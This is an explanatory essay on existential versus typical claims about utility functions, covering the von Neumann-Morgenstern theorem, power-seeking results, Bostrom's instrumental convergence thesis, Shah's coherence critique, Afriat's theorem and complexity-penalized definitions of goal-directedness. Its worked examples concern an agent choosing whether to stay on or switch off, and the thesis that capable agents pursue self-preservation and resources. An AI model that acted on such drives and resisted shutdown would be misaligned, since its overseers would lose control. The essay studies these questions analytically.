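# Some utility function or most utility functions: two kinds of claim in the theory of agents

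## What it means to say that some, most or every utility function has a property

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use utility functions to describe the goals of an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Much of the theory of agents consists of claims that link utility functions to behaviour, and two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. An existential claim is that at least one utility function has a certain property, such as making a given behaviour the best one available. A typical claim is that most utility functions have the property, under a stated way of counting or weighing them. Both kinds appear in arguments about how very capable artificial agents would behave, and people who accept the same theorems have drawn different conclusions from them.

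### Outcomes, rewards and policies

The word "outcome" means different things in different parts of this literature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most contemporary authors include in an outcome any fact about the decision-maker's situation that matters to her, so a full description of an outcome strictly describes a whole world. Other authors use the word for something much narrower, such as the final position in a game, or something longer, such as the complete record of what an agent did and observed. The set of things to which a utility function assigns numbers is called its domain, and a claim about utility functions can be true for one domain and false for another.

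Computer scientists who study agents that act over many steps usually start from a reward function, which assigns a number to each state the agent passes through. The agent's score is the sum of these rewards over time, usually discounted. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, the first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each situation, and it is optimal when no other policy has a higher score. Policies that tie for the highest score are all optimal, so this report calls a policy "best" only when it is the sole optimal one.

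A small example shows most of what is at issue. An agent has two actions available. One switches it off permanently, which leads to the end state Off. The other keeps it running and leads to a second choice, between end states A and B. If the domain is the set of end states, a utility function consists of three numbers, u(Off), u(A) and u(B). A policy has to cover both choices, so there are four policies, but the two that begin by switching off lead to the same end state, which leaves three outcomes to compare. With u(Off) = 0, u(A) = 2 and u(B) = 5, the best option is to stay on and pick B. At the first choice, the agent only has to compare u(Off) with the larger of u(A) and u(B).

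The example also works with a reward function if the end states last forever and the agent maximizes its average reward per step, because the rewards it collects on the way then don't affect the long-run average.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The best-known existential claim about utility functions is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They start from preferences and derive the numbers. The preferences range over lotteries, which are gambles with stated probabilities, such as "A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.3". The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability: here, 0.7 × u(A) + 0.3 × u(B). The theorem needs four axioms:

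- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks L₁ at least as high as L₂, and L₂ at least as high as L₃, it ranks L₁ at least as high as L₃.
- Continuity: if L₂ lies between L₁ and L₃ in the ranking, some mixture of L₁ and L₃ is exactly as good as L₂.
- Independence: mixing L₁ and L₂ with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the agent prefers.

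If an agent's preferences obey all four, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to multiplication by a positive constant and addition of a constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to temperature, which can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

Suppose the agent in the example likes A most and B least, with Off in between. Set u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 0. By continuity, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between Off for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. If p = 0.7, set u(Off) = 0.7. The remaining axioms guarantee that numbers found this way also rank every other lottery correctly.

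The theorem is thus a claim of existence. The agent need not calculate with the function or be aware of it, and philosophers disagree about whether the numbers correspond to anything real in the agent, such as strength of desire, or are only a convenient record of its preferences. The axioms also allow any ranking of the end states, so an agent can obey them whether it likes Off best or least. But they exclude certain patterns across several choices. An agent that prefers A to B, B to Off, and Off to A violates transitivity, and no utility function over those three end states represents its preferences. A single decision at the fork cannot reveal such a violation.

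### Three claims about the fork

Take all the utility functions over Off, A and B, and consider three claims about them:

- Some utility function makes Off best.
- Every utility function makes staying on best.
- Most utility functions make staying on best.

The utility function with u(Off) = 1 and u(A) = u(B) = 0 shows that the "some" claim is true and the "every" claim is false.

To check the "most" claim, one can draw the three values independently from one continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Ties then have probability zero, and the procedure treats the three end states alike, so each has a 1/3 chance of receiving the highest value. Staying on is best whenever A or B has the highest value, which happens with probability 2/3. The result is the same for any continuous distribution. Counting rankings also gives 2/3, since Off comes first in two of the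 six strict orders of the three end states.

The "most" claim becomes false if u(Off) is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, while u(A) and u(B) are still drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Half the time, u(Off) exceeds 1 and is the largest of the three. The other half of the time, all three values are uniform between 0 and 1, so u(Off) is the largest with probability 1/3. Off is therefore best with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The other two claims keep their truth values because the set of possible utility functions is still the set of all triples of numbers.

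The change was in the measure, the rule that gives each set of utility functions a weight. Of "some", "all" and "most", only "most" needs such a rule, as logicians' definitions show. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005), "some As are B" is true when the sets A and B overlap, and "all As are B" is true when nothing in A lies outside B. A single member of A can prove the first true or the second false. "Most As are B" is true when the As that are B outnumber the As that are not, so checking it requires comparing sizes.

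Counting is enough to define "most" for a finite set, but there are infinitely many utility functions over Off, A and B. The functions that make Off best can be paired one to one with those that make staying on best, so the two sets are the same size. Judged by size alone, then, neither "most utility functions make staying on best" nor "most utility functions make Off best" is true. Counting functions is also a problem because u and 2u + 3 represent the same preferences, so every set of preferences corresponds to infinitely many functions. A measure removes both problems, but we have to choose which measure to use.

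When counting is possible, it is also a choice of weights, because it gives every item the same weight. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the leading typical claims about reward functions. Turner, Smith and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "most" rests on a count, although some of the functions counted may be more likely than others to occur in practice. They also point out that putting all the weight on a single reward function can make the probability that a given action is optimal either 1 or 0, depending on the function chosen.

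The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Generalized Quantifiers* take "most" to mean more than half by default, but acknowledge that speakers often mean a large majority. A property that two thirds of utility functions have meets the first standard but might not meet the second, so it is safer to state the fraction.

### The order of the quantifiers

Existential claims about agents often begin with a second quantifier, as in "for every behaviour, there is a utility function that makes it best". This is true of all three courses of action in the example, since one can assign the highest number to whichever end state the behaviour leads to. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, shows how to construct such a utility function for any behaviour. Claims about most utility functions instead have the form "for most utility functions, the best behaviour has property P", where P might be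 "the agent stays on".

We can picture the difference by drawing an arrow from each utility function to the behaviour that is best for it. "For every behaviour there is a utility function" means that at least one arrow points to every behaviour. "For most utility functions the best behaviour has property P" means that most of the arrows, by weight, point to behaviours with P. Both claims can be true at once. If staying on gave the agent a choice among 99 end states instead of two, and values were drawn independently from one continuous distribution, staying on would be best with probability 99/100. But Off would still be best for the function that assigns 1 to Off and 0 to everything else, and every behaviour would still have a utility function that makes it best.

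A single utility function that makes the opposite behaviour best therefore does not refute a typical claim. In the 2/3 result, such functions have a third of the weight. It is also a mistake to conclude from a typical claim that the exceptions are incoherent or impossible to build.

### What each claim rules out

The content of a claim is what it rules out or makes less likely. Suppose an observer knows only that the agent at the fork maximizes some utility function over the three end states. The claim that some function makes Off best does not help the observer predict the agent's move, but it does rule out the thesis that every goal requires staying on.

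The claim that every utility function makes staying on the best option would be far more informative if it were true. No agent that maximized utility would then ever switch itself off, whatever its goals.

The claim that most functions make staying on best excludes neither move. It helps predict the agent's move only if the measure is also a prior, meaning that the weights are the observer's probabilities for which utility function the agent has. Then the probability of Off is 1/3, and the agent's move becomes evidence. Suppose the observer starts with even odds between the hypothesis that the agent tosses a fair coin at the fork and the hypothesis that it maximizes a utility function drawn by the equal-chances procedure. If the agent stays on, the odds shift to 4 to 3 in favour of the maximizer. If it switches off, they shift to 3 to 2 in favour of the coin. The bare hypothesis that the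 agent's move is best under some utility function is consistent with both moves and yields no such odds. If the 2/3 is only a share of an abstract set, with no link to how agents come by their goals, it supports no prediction either.

Existential claims can be false. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which an agent can stay in either of two neighbouring states or alternate between them forever. No reward function over states makes alternating strictly best. If one state has the higher reward, the agent does better to stay there, and if the rewards are equal, alternating only ties with staying. The claim "some reward function makes alternating strictly best" is therefore false for reward functions over states, and an observer who saw the agent alternate would learn something about it. The claim becomes true for reward functions over whole histories, because one of them assigns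 1 to the alternating history and 0 to all others.

### Bostrom's "wide range of final goals"

Much of the interest in these distinctions comes from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the instrumental convergence thesis, whose wording fits neither kind of claim exactly. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, among them self-preservation, cognitive enhancement and the acquisition of resources. In his formulation, attaining these means makes an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals" and in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

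To say that a wide range of utility functions has a property is to say that those functions are varied, not that they make up a large proportion of all utility functions. In the fork example, staying on is best for a wide range of utility functions. Off is also best for a wide range, since infinitely many functions favor it and they include every possible relation between the values of A and B. Two opposing claims about a wide range can therefore both be true, while two opposing claims about "most" utility functions cannot both be true under a single measure. Just before the formal statement, Bostrom uses stronger words, saying that the means are useful for "almost any final goal" and that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue them. That is a typical claim with a high threshold, and he gives no measure for it.

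The thesis is also weaker in one respect than a claim about optimal behaviour, because a means can raise the chances of reaching a goal without being part of the best plan for reaching it, for example if obtaining it takes too much time or effort. Bostrom allows for this in the cases of technology and resources.

Bostrom's other thesis in the same paper, the orthogonality thesis, is easier to classify because it is a claim about which agents are possible. An agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. Bostrom adds that such an agent need not be easy to build, and the thesis does not cover how common such agents would be.

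Bostrom hopes to use instrumental convergence to predict some aspects of a superintelligent agent's behaviour while knowing virtually nothing about its final goals. This requires most of the probability to lie on goals that favour the means in question, which is more than a wide range of goals favouring them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow keeps Bostrom's "wide range" when he restates the thesis, and then supposes a superintelligent agent, Sia, about whose intrinsic desires we know nothing. Turner and colleagues use "most" instead, and say that optimal policies "tend to" take an action when it is optimal for most reward functions.

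## The view that fitting some utility function says nothing about behaviour

Some forecasts about artificial intelligence hold that any sufficiently intelligent machine will act like an agent with goals. They rest on the existential claim that some utility function must fit the machine's behaviour. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objected that for any behaviour, even behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed, there is some utility function that fits it.

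### The inference Shah opposes

The forecast starts from what AI safety researchers call coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent whose choices fit no utility function follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy would never leave it worse off and would certainly leave it better off in at least one situation. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. The agent would pay a little to swap its apple for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and a little more to get its apple back.

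People are unlikely to catch a machine far more intelligent than themselves in such a mistake, since the machine could notice it too. It might leave a flaw alone because fixing it was not worth the effort, but then people would not find a way to exploit the flaw either. So the machine should look to us as if it maximizes expected utility. Many people think that expected utility maximizers are dangerous, so the argument appears to show that a machine this intelligent would be dangerous, without using any other facts about it.

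Shah accepts that a superintelligent machine would look like a maximizer of expected utility, but he denies that danger follows from this. He argues that the familiar dangers come from goal-directed agents or from agents that explicitly maximize a reward. He uses "goal-directed" intuitively, without formally defining it.

Shah argues against inferring goals from intelligence alone. He does not dispute another reason to expect goal-directed machines, which is that people are particularly likely to build them. He agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent machine that only twitches, but that is an empirical fact about people, or about whatever process produces agents. Such a machine is possible in principle, since part of it could predict the future very accurately without affecting the machine's movements. Shah also expects that an agent that contains an explicit utility function and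 maximizes it would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone has managed to write down must be fairly simple.

He makes a similar point about *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro that is an early source for the idea of instrumental convergence. Omohundro assumes that an AI system has goals it tries to accomplish and derives expected utility maximization from them, so his paper cannot show that intelligent systems must have goals. The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a separate objection to the premises of coherence arguments in "There are no coherence theorems".

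### A utility function for any policy

Shah's construction takes any policy and produces a utility function for it. Let h be the history up to the present, meaning everything the agent has observed and done, and let a be an action it could take next. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if a is the action the policy takes after h, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The agent's score is the sum of these numbers over time. The policy gets 1 at every step, which is the maximum for a step. Any policy that acts differently at some step gets 0 there and so has a lower score. The original policy is therefore the best one, and this proof works no matter what that policy does.

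A robot can twitch or lie still at each step, and it always twitches. The utility function U assigns 1 to a twitch and 0 to lying still. With a discount rate of 0.9 and an infinite run, constant twitching scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Any other behaviour scores less. Skipping only the first twitch gives 9, and skipping only the third gives 9.19.

The robot might consist of a motor and a timer, and U appears only in the observer's description of it. Shah finds it hard to see such a robot as having preferences, so he thinks it makes little sense to talk about exploiting it. He says the same of an agent that follows an arbitrary policy.

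The construction needs a correction when the agent's actions affect how long the run lasts. Suppose constant twitching breaks the robot after three steps, while resting at the first step lets it run for ten. Without discounting, constant twitching scores 3, but resting once and then twitching nine times scores 9, so constant twitching is not optimal for U. Giving 1 for a step only if the whole history so far agrees with the policy fixes this, because after one departure every later step scores 0. Constant twitching still scores 3, and resting at the first step now scores 0.

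Jan Leike and colleagues had already used a reward of this stricter kind in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), for a more hopeful purpose. They let H be the set of histories in which an agent behaves as its user intends. If H is not empty, and the agent receives a reward every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H, then every optimal policy stays within H. A reward function for a well-behaved agent therefore exists. They call the example trivial, and point out that a learned reward model might be unable to represent this function, need too much data to learn it, or generalize badly. Their proof does not show that training would find the function, just as Shah's does not show that anyone would build the robot.

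The argument relies on letting U depend on both the action and the whole history. A reward of 1 for moving and 0 for staying makes constant alternation between two neighbouring states strictly best, which no reward over states alone can do.

But suppose the agent stays for two steps, moves, stays for two steps and moves again. It takes different actions in the same state, depending on what it did before. A reward that depends on the history can make this pattern strictly best, but a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot, because some policy that ignores the past always scores at least as well.

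Even with utility functions over whole histories, an agent that really tosses a coin at each step is an exception, because no such function makes the tossing strictly best. The agent's expected score is an average over the fixed courses of action it might end up following, and an average can't be higher than every number that goes into it, so coin-tossing can at most tie for best. An observer who sees a single run can still construct a function that ranks that run's sequence of actions first.

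Shah considers whether his construction leaves the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem without content. Most of the theorem's axioms concern lotteries, so if the observer knows exactly what each action leads to, the only remaining requirement is that the agent's ranking of outcomes be transitive. When the outcomes are whole histories, the agent brings about only one of them, and ranking that one above the others meets the requirement. The theorem can still guide an agent that already has preferences over outcomes and has to act under uncertainty.

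### The reward function that is zero everywhere

A related, older result from machine learning uses a much simpler function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how to infer a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. One of these assigns zero to every state, so every policy scores zero and all policies tie for best. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls this solution silly, though it is always available.

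Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition behind the result. Let V(s) be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from state s if it keeps to its policy. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it chooses gives the next state an expected V at least as high as any other action would. The reward for the current state doesn't affect the comparison because the agent receives it whichever action it takes. If all rewards are zero, V is zero everywhere and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds for every policy.

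Excluding the zero function is not enough to recover the true reward from behaviour. Joar Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), call a reward function trivial on a set of policies if all of them get the same score. Even if we exclude every trivial function, many of those left cannot be told apart by behaviour. Suppose we choose any number Φ(s) for each state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount rate. When we add up the discounted rewards along a history, the Φ terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state. If Φ averages zero over the possible starting states, every policy keeps its old expected score, so no observation of how an agent acts in that environment could distinguish the original reward function from the altered one.

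All this assumes that the observer knows the agent is acting optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong drop that assumption and find an ambiguity that observing the agent's policy cannot resolve. The twitching robot's goal, for example, might be to twitch, which it does perfectly, or to stay still, which it is perfectly bad at doing.

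The zero function and Shah's construction both prove that any given policy is optimal for some utility function. The zero function does this for every policy at once by rating them all equally, so a critic could reject it by requiring the observed policy to be strictly better than its rivals. Shah's construction meets that requirement for any policy that does not randomize, because it produces a separate function for each policy and assigns lower utility to every departure from that policy. However, it needs a larger domain, whereas the zero function works even when rewards attach only to states.

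Ng and Russell addressed the ambiguity by posing an optimization problem that favours reward functions under which the observed policy is optimal and beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Under the zero function, there is no margin. Shah's U would give a wide margin, but their method doesn't consider it because their reward functions assign numbers to states.

### Whether behaviour over time can be incoherent

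In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo broadly agrees with Shah but thinks the problem starts earlier. He responds to a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms apply to an agent's preferences at one moment among lotteries, most of which it never faces, whereas Yudkowsky's claim is about what we observe an agent do over time. Connecting the axioms to observed behaviour requires a definition of coherence for a series of actual choices, and Ngo tries two.

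On one of them, outcomes are trajectories, complete courses of events from the beginning of the universe to its end, so no series of choices can be incoherent. Ngo imagines a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go to Berkeley and $50 to return. Yudkowsky uses this case as an example of incoherence. But if outcomes are trajectories, the trip shows only that the traveller prefers going in a circle to the alternatives.

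On the other definition, an outcome is the state of the world at one instant. Each state has a fixed value, and its utility is that value plus the expected value of the best course of action from then on. The agent is coherent if it has always chosen the action with the highest expected utility. The round trip is therefore incoherent if the traveller could have stayed put. Ngo has three objections to this definition.

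The mildest objection is that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. Ngo is willing to set this aside for very intelligent machines, because they would have reason to protect their current one.

Ngo puts more weight on the goals that the definition excludes. For example, someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world contains enough information to settle whether the writer succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might be lost or false. Shah suggested to him the case of a musician who wants to play the whole of a great song. The musician would not fulfil that wish by playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo thinks people who care about following moral rules or acting virtuously also have preferences over trajectories.

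His last objection is that the traveller never gets back to the same state. When she returns to San Francisco, she is older and remembers the trip. A utility function over states may assign very different values to the states before and after the trip. So under this definition, too, no series of real choices is incoherent.

We could ignore small differences and count only the features of the world that people consider important. Ngo replies that the standard coherence arguments would then no longer apply, since no axiom requires an agent to ignore what people ignore. He would rather give up formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour and use Shah's openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. In a note he later added to the essay, he doubts that his two definitions are useful but stands by the essay's general argument.

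The objection about returning to the same state applies only to the real world, as Ngo's title suggests. In a mathematical model with a few states, an agent can return to exactly the state it left, and its choices can conflict with every utility function over those states. The difficulty is deciding which real situations count as the same state, which an observer must do before interpreting the evidence.

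### From excluding nothing to predicting nothing

Shah's reasoning, as AI Impacts summarises it, is that coherence arguments exclude no behaviour, so they are consistent with behaviour without goals and therefore do not imply goal-directed behaviour. This inference is valid, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, grants that his argument is technically sound. But the reply claims that he misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

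Knowing that an agent is a utility maximizer may make some behaviours more likely than they were before, depending on exactly what the observer has learned.

Suppose the observer learns only that some utility function over whole histories makes the agent's policy optimal. This is true of every policy, so by Bayes' rule, learning it doesn't change the probability of any behaviour.

The observer might instead learn that the agent got a utility function from some process and acts optimally for it. This can also be compatible with every behaviour, but it can change the probabilities. Suppose a robot runs for ten steps and either twitches or rests at each. If it decides each step by tossing a fair coin, it twitches at all ten with probability 1/1024. Suppose instead that it maximizes a utility function whose values are drawn independently from one continuous distribution. If the function assigns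 a value to each of the 1,024 possible histories, every history is equally likely to be best, so constant twitching again has probability 1/1024. If the function assigns values only to the total number of twitches, there are eleven possible totals, from zero to ten, and constant twitching is best with probability 1/11.

In both versions, every one of the 1,024 histories is optimal for some utility function, so the observer can't rule any of them out. Yet in the version that counts twitches, constant twitching is about 93 times as likely as it is under coin-tossing. So even when no behaviour can be ruled out, some behaviours can be predicted to be more likely than others if they are optimal for a larger share of the utility functions, provided the shares reflect how the agent got its function. Turner and colleagues use such differences to work out what to expect from an agent whose reward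 function is uncertain.

Shah relies on a difference of this kind himself when he discusses the warning that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, someone could mistakenly assign 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. That function would be slightly wrong, but the error would lead only to a stubbed toe. The warning applies to functions that are wrong about some high-level concept, such as whether people care if their experiences reflect reality. Shah describes these as "a very rarefied, particular distribution of utility functions". Anyone who applies the warning to a particular machine needs a reason to think that its utility function comes from that distribution, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do not provide one.

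## The view that fitting a utility function says something when the choice of function is limited

Shah's construction lets the observer write the utility function after seeing the behaviour, and the function can depend on every detail of that behaviour. If the function must come from a class fixed in advance, some behaviours may fit no function in the class, so the claim that some function fits can be false. Several of Shah's critics accept his proof but think the claim becomes informative once the choice of function is limited. They have proposed different limits: requiring the function to match the agent's real preferences, letting it depend only on a short list of things, or penalising complicated functions.

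### Preferences inside the agent

Grace limits the choice of function by looking at the agent's own preferences and beliefs. In her view, coherence arguments apply to behaviour together with the preferences and beliefs that produce it, so finding a utility function that fits the behaviour is not enough to show that the agent is coherent. Her example is an assistant program that buys things for its user. It agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades for $7 to a version with added morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership with classes the user can't attend. An observer can find a utility function that fits this behaviour, since the program might prefer that exact sequence of deals. But if the program contains mechanisms that favour a membership, a better membership and saving money, and it weighs these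 differently from one comparison to the next, then by its own standards it is giving money away for nothing and has a reason to change.

Grace thinks such reasons can affect agents in three ways. An agent may revise its own conflicting preferences, its designers or a selection process may favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She guesses that these routes all push agents towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting a particular sequence of red and blue purchases. It then wants nearly the same things as before but wastes less in pursuing them. Grace does not know how strong the pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years, humans still choose inconsistently in well-known tests with lotteries.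 The arguments also don't obviously apply to a system that has nothing like preferences.

The reply depends on preferences being more than a summary of behaviour. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying the car. The second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument.

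In the discussion that followed Grace's essay, Ngo objected that she never explains what the corresponding parts of a single agent would be. She comes closest in a footnote, where she describes a preference as roughly whatever tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This again defines preferences by behaviour, so he thinks Shah's criticism still applies. Ngo compares utility to the health points of computer game characters. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and doctors might find a similar score useful for deciding whom to treat first, but trying to increase health points would be a bad way to design an artificial liver.

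Shah answered that he had only been arguing against inferring goals from intelligence alone. He accepted that the coherence arguments work if an agent already cares about things and those things are probably simple. Grace then distinguished weakly having goals (having some drive towards something at least sometimes) from strongly having them (pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively). The two agreed that coherence arguments can help explain how an agent gets from weak goals to strong ones. Shah still thought the step from intelligence to weak goals was poorly supported. He questioned, for example, whether the language model GPT-3 cared about things.

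Another participant, Adam Shimi, thought the usual mistake was to treat every utility function as equally meaningful. A function that singles out one exact course of events doesn't look like a goal, and he expected a suitably restricted class of functions to capture most of what matters about goal-directedness. Economists have worked with one such class for decades.

### Afriat's theorem

A shopper with a budget faces a list of prices and buys a bundle, which is some amount of each good. The utility function is defined over bundles. A single function has to account for all of the shopper's purchases, and it has to assign higher utility to more of any good. These conditions exclude the functions that made Shah's claim so easy to satisfy. The function that is zero everywhere fails because it doesn't assign higher utility to more of a good. A function that assigns high utility to whatever the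 shopper did on each occasion fails because a bundle must have the same utility on every occasion.

A shopper who buys bundle A when bundle B would have cost no more reveals a preference for A over B. The preference is strict if B would have cost less. Preferences can also be revealed through a chain, so if A is revealed preferred to B and B to C, then A is revealed preferred to C. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) is the condition that if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain, then the shopper never bought B when A would have cost less.

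The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function of this kind rationalizes it. A violation rules out every such function. If B cost less than A when the shopper bought A, she could have afforded slightly more of everything in B. That larger bundle is better than B, and she still chose A, so u(A) must be greater than u(B). If a chain leads back from B to A, then u(B) must also be at least u(A), which is impossible.

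The harder half of the proof constructs a function for any record that passes. Let xᵢ be the bundle the shopper bought on occasion i, pⱼ the prices on occasion j, and pⱼ·x the cost of bundle x at those prices. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, state the central step: GARP holds exactly when there are numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that, for every pair of occasions,

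Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ).

Let u(x) be the smallest value of Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(x − xⱼ) across all occasions j. The inequalities ensure that u(xᵢ) = Uᵢ. Any other bundle the shopper could have afforded on occasion i costs no more than xᵢ, so its term for that occasion is at most Uᵢ, and so is its utility. Every purchase on the record is therefore optimal under u.

The function built this way is continuous and concave, meaning that the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the corresponding average of their utilities. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey, points out that economists often assume continuity and concavity, but no finite record of purchases could count against them, because any record that fits some function under which a small improvement is always possible also fits a continuous, concave one. So only some restrictions on the class of functions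 exclude any behaviour. The survey also notes that a computer can easily check GARP, since finding the numbers is a linear programming problem.

### How easily a random chooser passes

Suppose a shopper makes two trips to buy two goods, with 2 to spend each time. On the first trip, good x costs 1 and good y costs 2, so she can buy any bundle with x + 2y = 2. On the second, the prices are swapped, so she can buy any bundle with 2x + y = 2.

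Suppose she first buys 0.4 of x and 0.8 of y, and then 0.8 of x and 0.4 of y. Her second bundle would have cost 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 at the first prices, and her first bundle would have cost the same at the second prices. Each time, she could have bought the other bundle for less than she spent. No utility function that increases in both goods can make both purchases optimal.

A first bundle (x, y) is affordable at the second prices when 2x + y ≤ 2. Substituting y = 1 − x/2 from the first budget gives x ≤ 2/3. Since x can range from 0 to 2 on that budget, this covers a third of the possible ways to split the money. The same calculation applies to the second purchase with the goods swapped. Leaving aside exact ties, the shopper violates GARP if and only if she spends more than two thirds of her money on whichever good is more expensive both times.

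If the shopper splits her spending uniformly at random, independently on each occasion, she violates GARP with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so she passes with probability 8/9. Seeing a shopper pass is therefore weak evidence that she maximizes utility. An observer who started with even odds between a utility maximizer and a random chooser should now favour the maximizer by only 9 to 8. A failure would be far more informative, because it would rule out a utility maximizer.

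Economists have two closely related measures of how demanding such a test is. In the 1980s, Stephen Bronars proposed using the probability that a random chooser fails, which here is 1/9. Reinhard Selten's measure, the Area, is the size of the set of choices a theory allows divided by the size of the set of all possible choices. Here it is 8/9 if size is measured by spending shares. Selten corrected a theory's success rate by subtracting the Area from the share of observed cases that fit. If 95 per cent of real shoppers passed this test, the corrected figure would be only about 6 per cent.

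Both calculations need a measure over behaviours. We can check whether a record passes GARP without assigning weights, but we need weights to know how surprising a pass is, and the answer depends on which weights we use. If random choosers spend all their money on one good, picked by a coin toss on each occasion, they choose the more expensive good both times with probability 1/4, so only 3/4 of them pass. These weights apply to ways of spending money and aren't derived from weights on utility functions, so we can't infer from the 8/9 what share of utility functions would lead to any particular purchase.

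The test also gets weaker as the number of goods grows. Crawford and Tian give an example with two budgets in which 40/49 of the possible pairs of choices pass, about 82 per cent. When they add a third good, the share rises to about 95 per cent. They then prove a general result for a fixed number of shopping trips. As long as relative prices stay within fixed bounds and continue to differ enough across goods, the share that passes with K goods is at least

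1 − C·exp(−cK),

where C counts the possible cycles among the trips and c is a positive constant. The share therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast.

This is because a violation needs a cycle of bundles, each revealed preferred to the next. Somewhere in any such cycle, the shopper could have afforded the bundle from another trip even though goods were on average more expensive, relative to her budget, than on that other trip. This is possible only if that bundle was concentrated on the goods whose prices had risen least or fallen. With hundreds of goods, nearly all ways of splitting a budget spread it thinly, much as nearly all long runs of coin tosses come out close to half heads, so a random chooser almost never picks a bundle concentrated enough for a violation.

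Describing outcomes in more detail thus makes a utility function rule out less, even when more of each good must be better. If the date of purchase were also part of the outcome, the shopper would never face the same bundle twice, and different values on different days could explain any record. Grace likewise accepts that one of her own agents would be under no internal pressure to change if it consistently valued red balls more on Tuesdays.

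### Charging for complexity

Another approach allows every utility function but penalizes those that take longer to describe. Ronny Fernandez takes this approach in a reply to Shah, which granted that Shah's argument was technically sound. Fernandez counts a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as a maximizer of expected utility. A program can predict Shah's twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that models the whole world and works out which movement Shah's function favours would make the same predictions but be much longer. For a chess program, describing the rules and the aim of winning may be shorter than listing its responses.

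Fernandez also offers a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to an observer whose best available model of it is a utility maximizer. Shah replied that this can reflect the observer's ignorance. For example, many people without technical training find it easiest to predict their laptops by treating them as if they had goals, but that is no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world.

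Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a definition of goal-directed intelligence that puts a number on the trade-off between performance and complexity. In simplified form, a policy's score for a utility function U is

−log₂(probability that a random policy does at least as well on U) − K(U),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. The policy's overall score is the highest it gets for any U.

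If a robot twitches and rests in an irregular pattern over ten steps, only one of the 1,024 possible patterns gets the top score under Shah's function for that pattern, which gives the robot 10 bits. But describing the function requires describing the pattern, which also takes about 10 bits, so subtracting the description length leaves about zero. A policy that beats strong chess players scores much higher, because "win at chess" is short to describe and hardly any random policy plays as well.

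The result depends on what "random policy" means. A robot that twitches a thousand times in a row fits a function with a very short description, so if random policies choose each action by coin toss, the robot scores almost 1,000 bits and looks highly intelligent. If simple policies are more probable, "always twitch" is a common draw and the robot scores low. Description lengths also vary with the programming language used.

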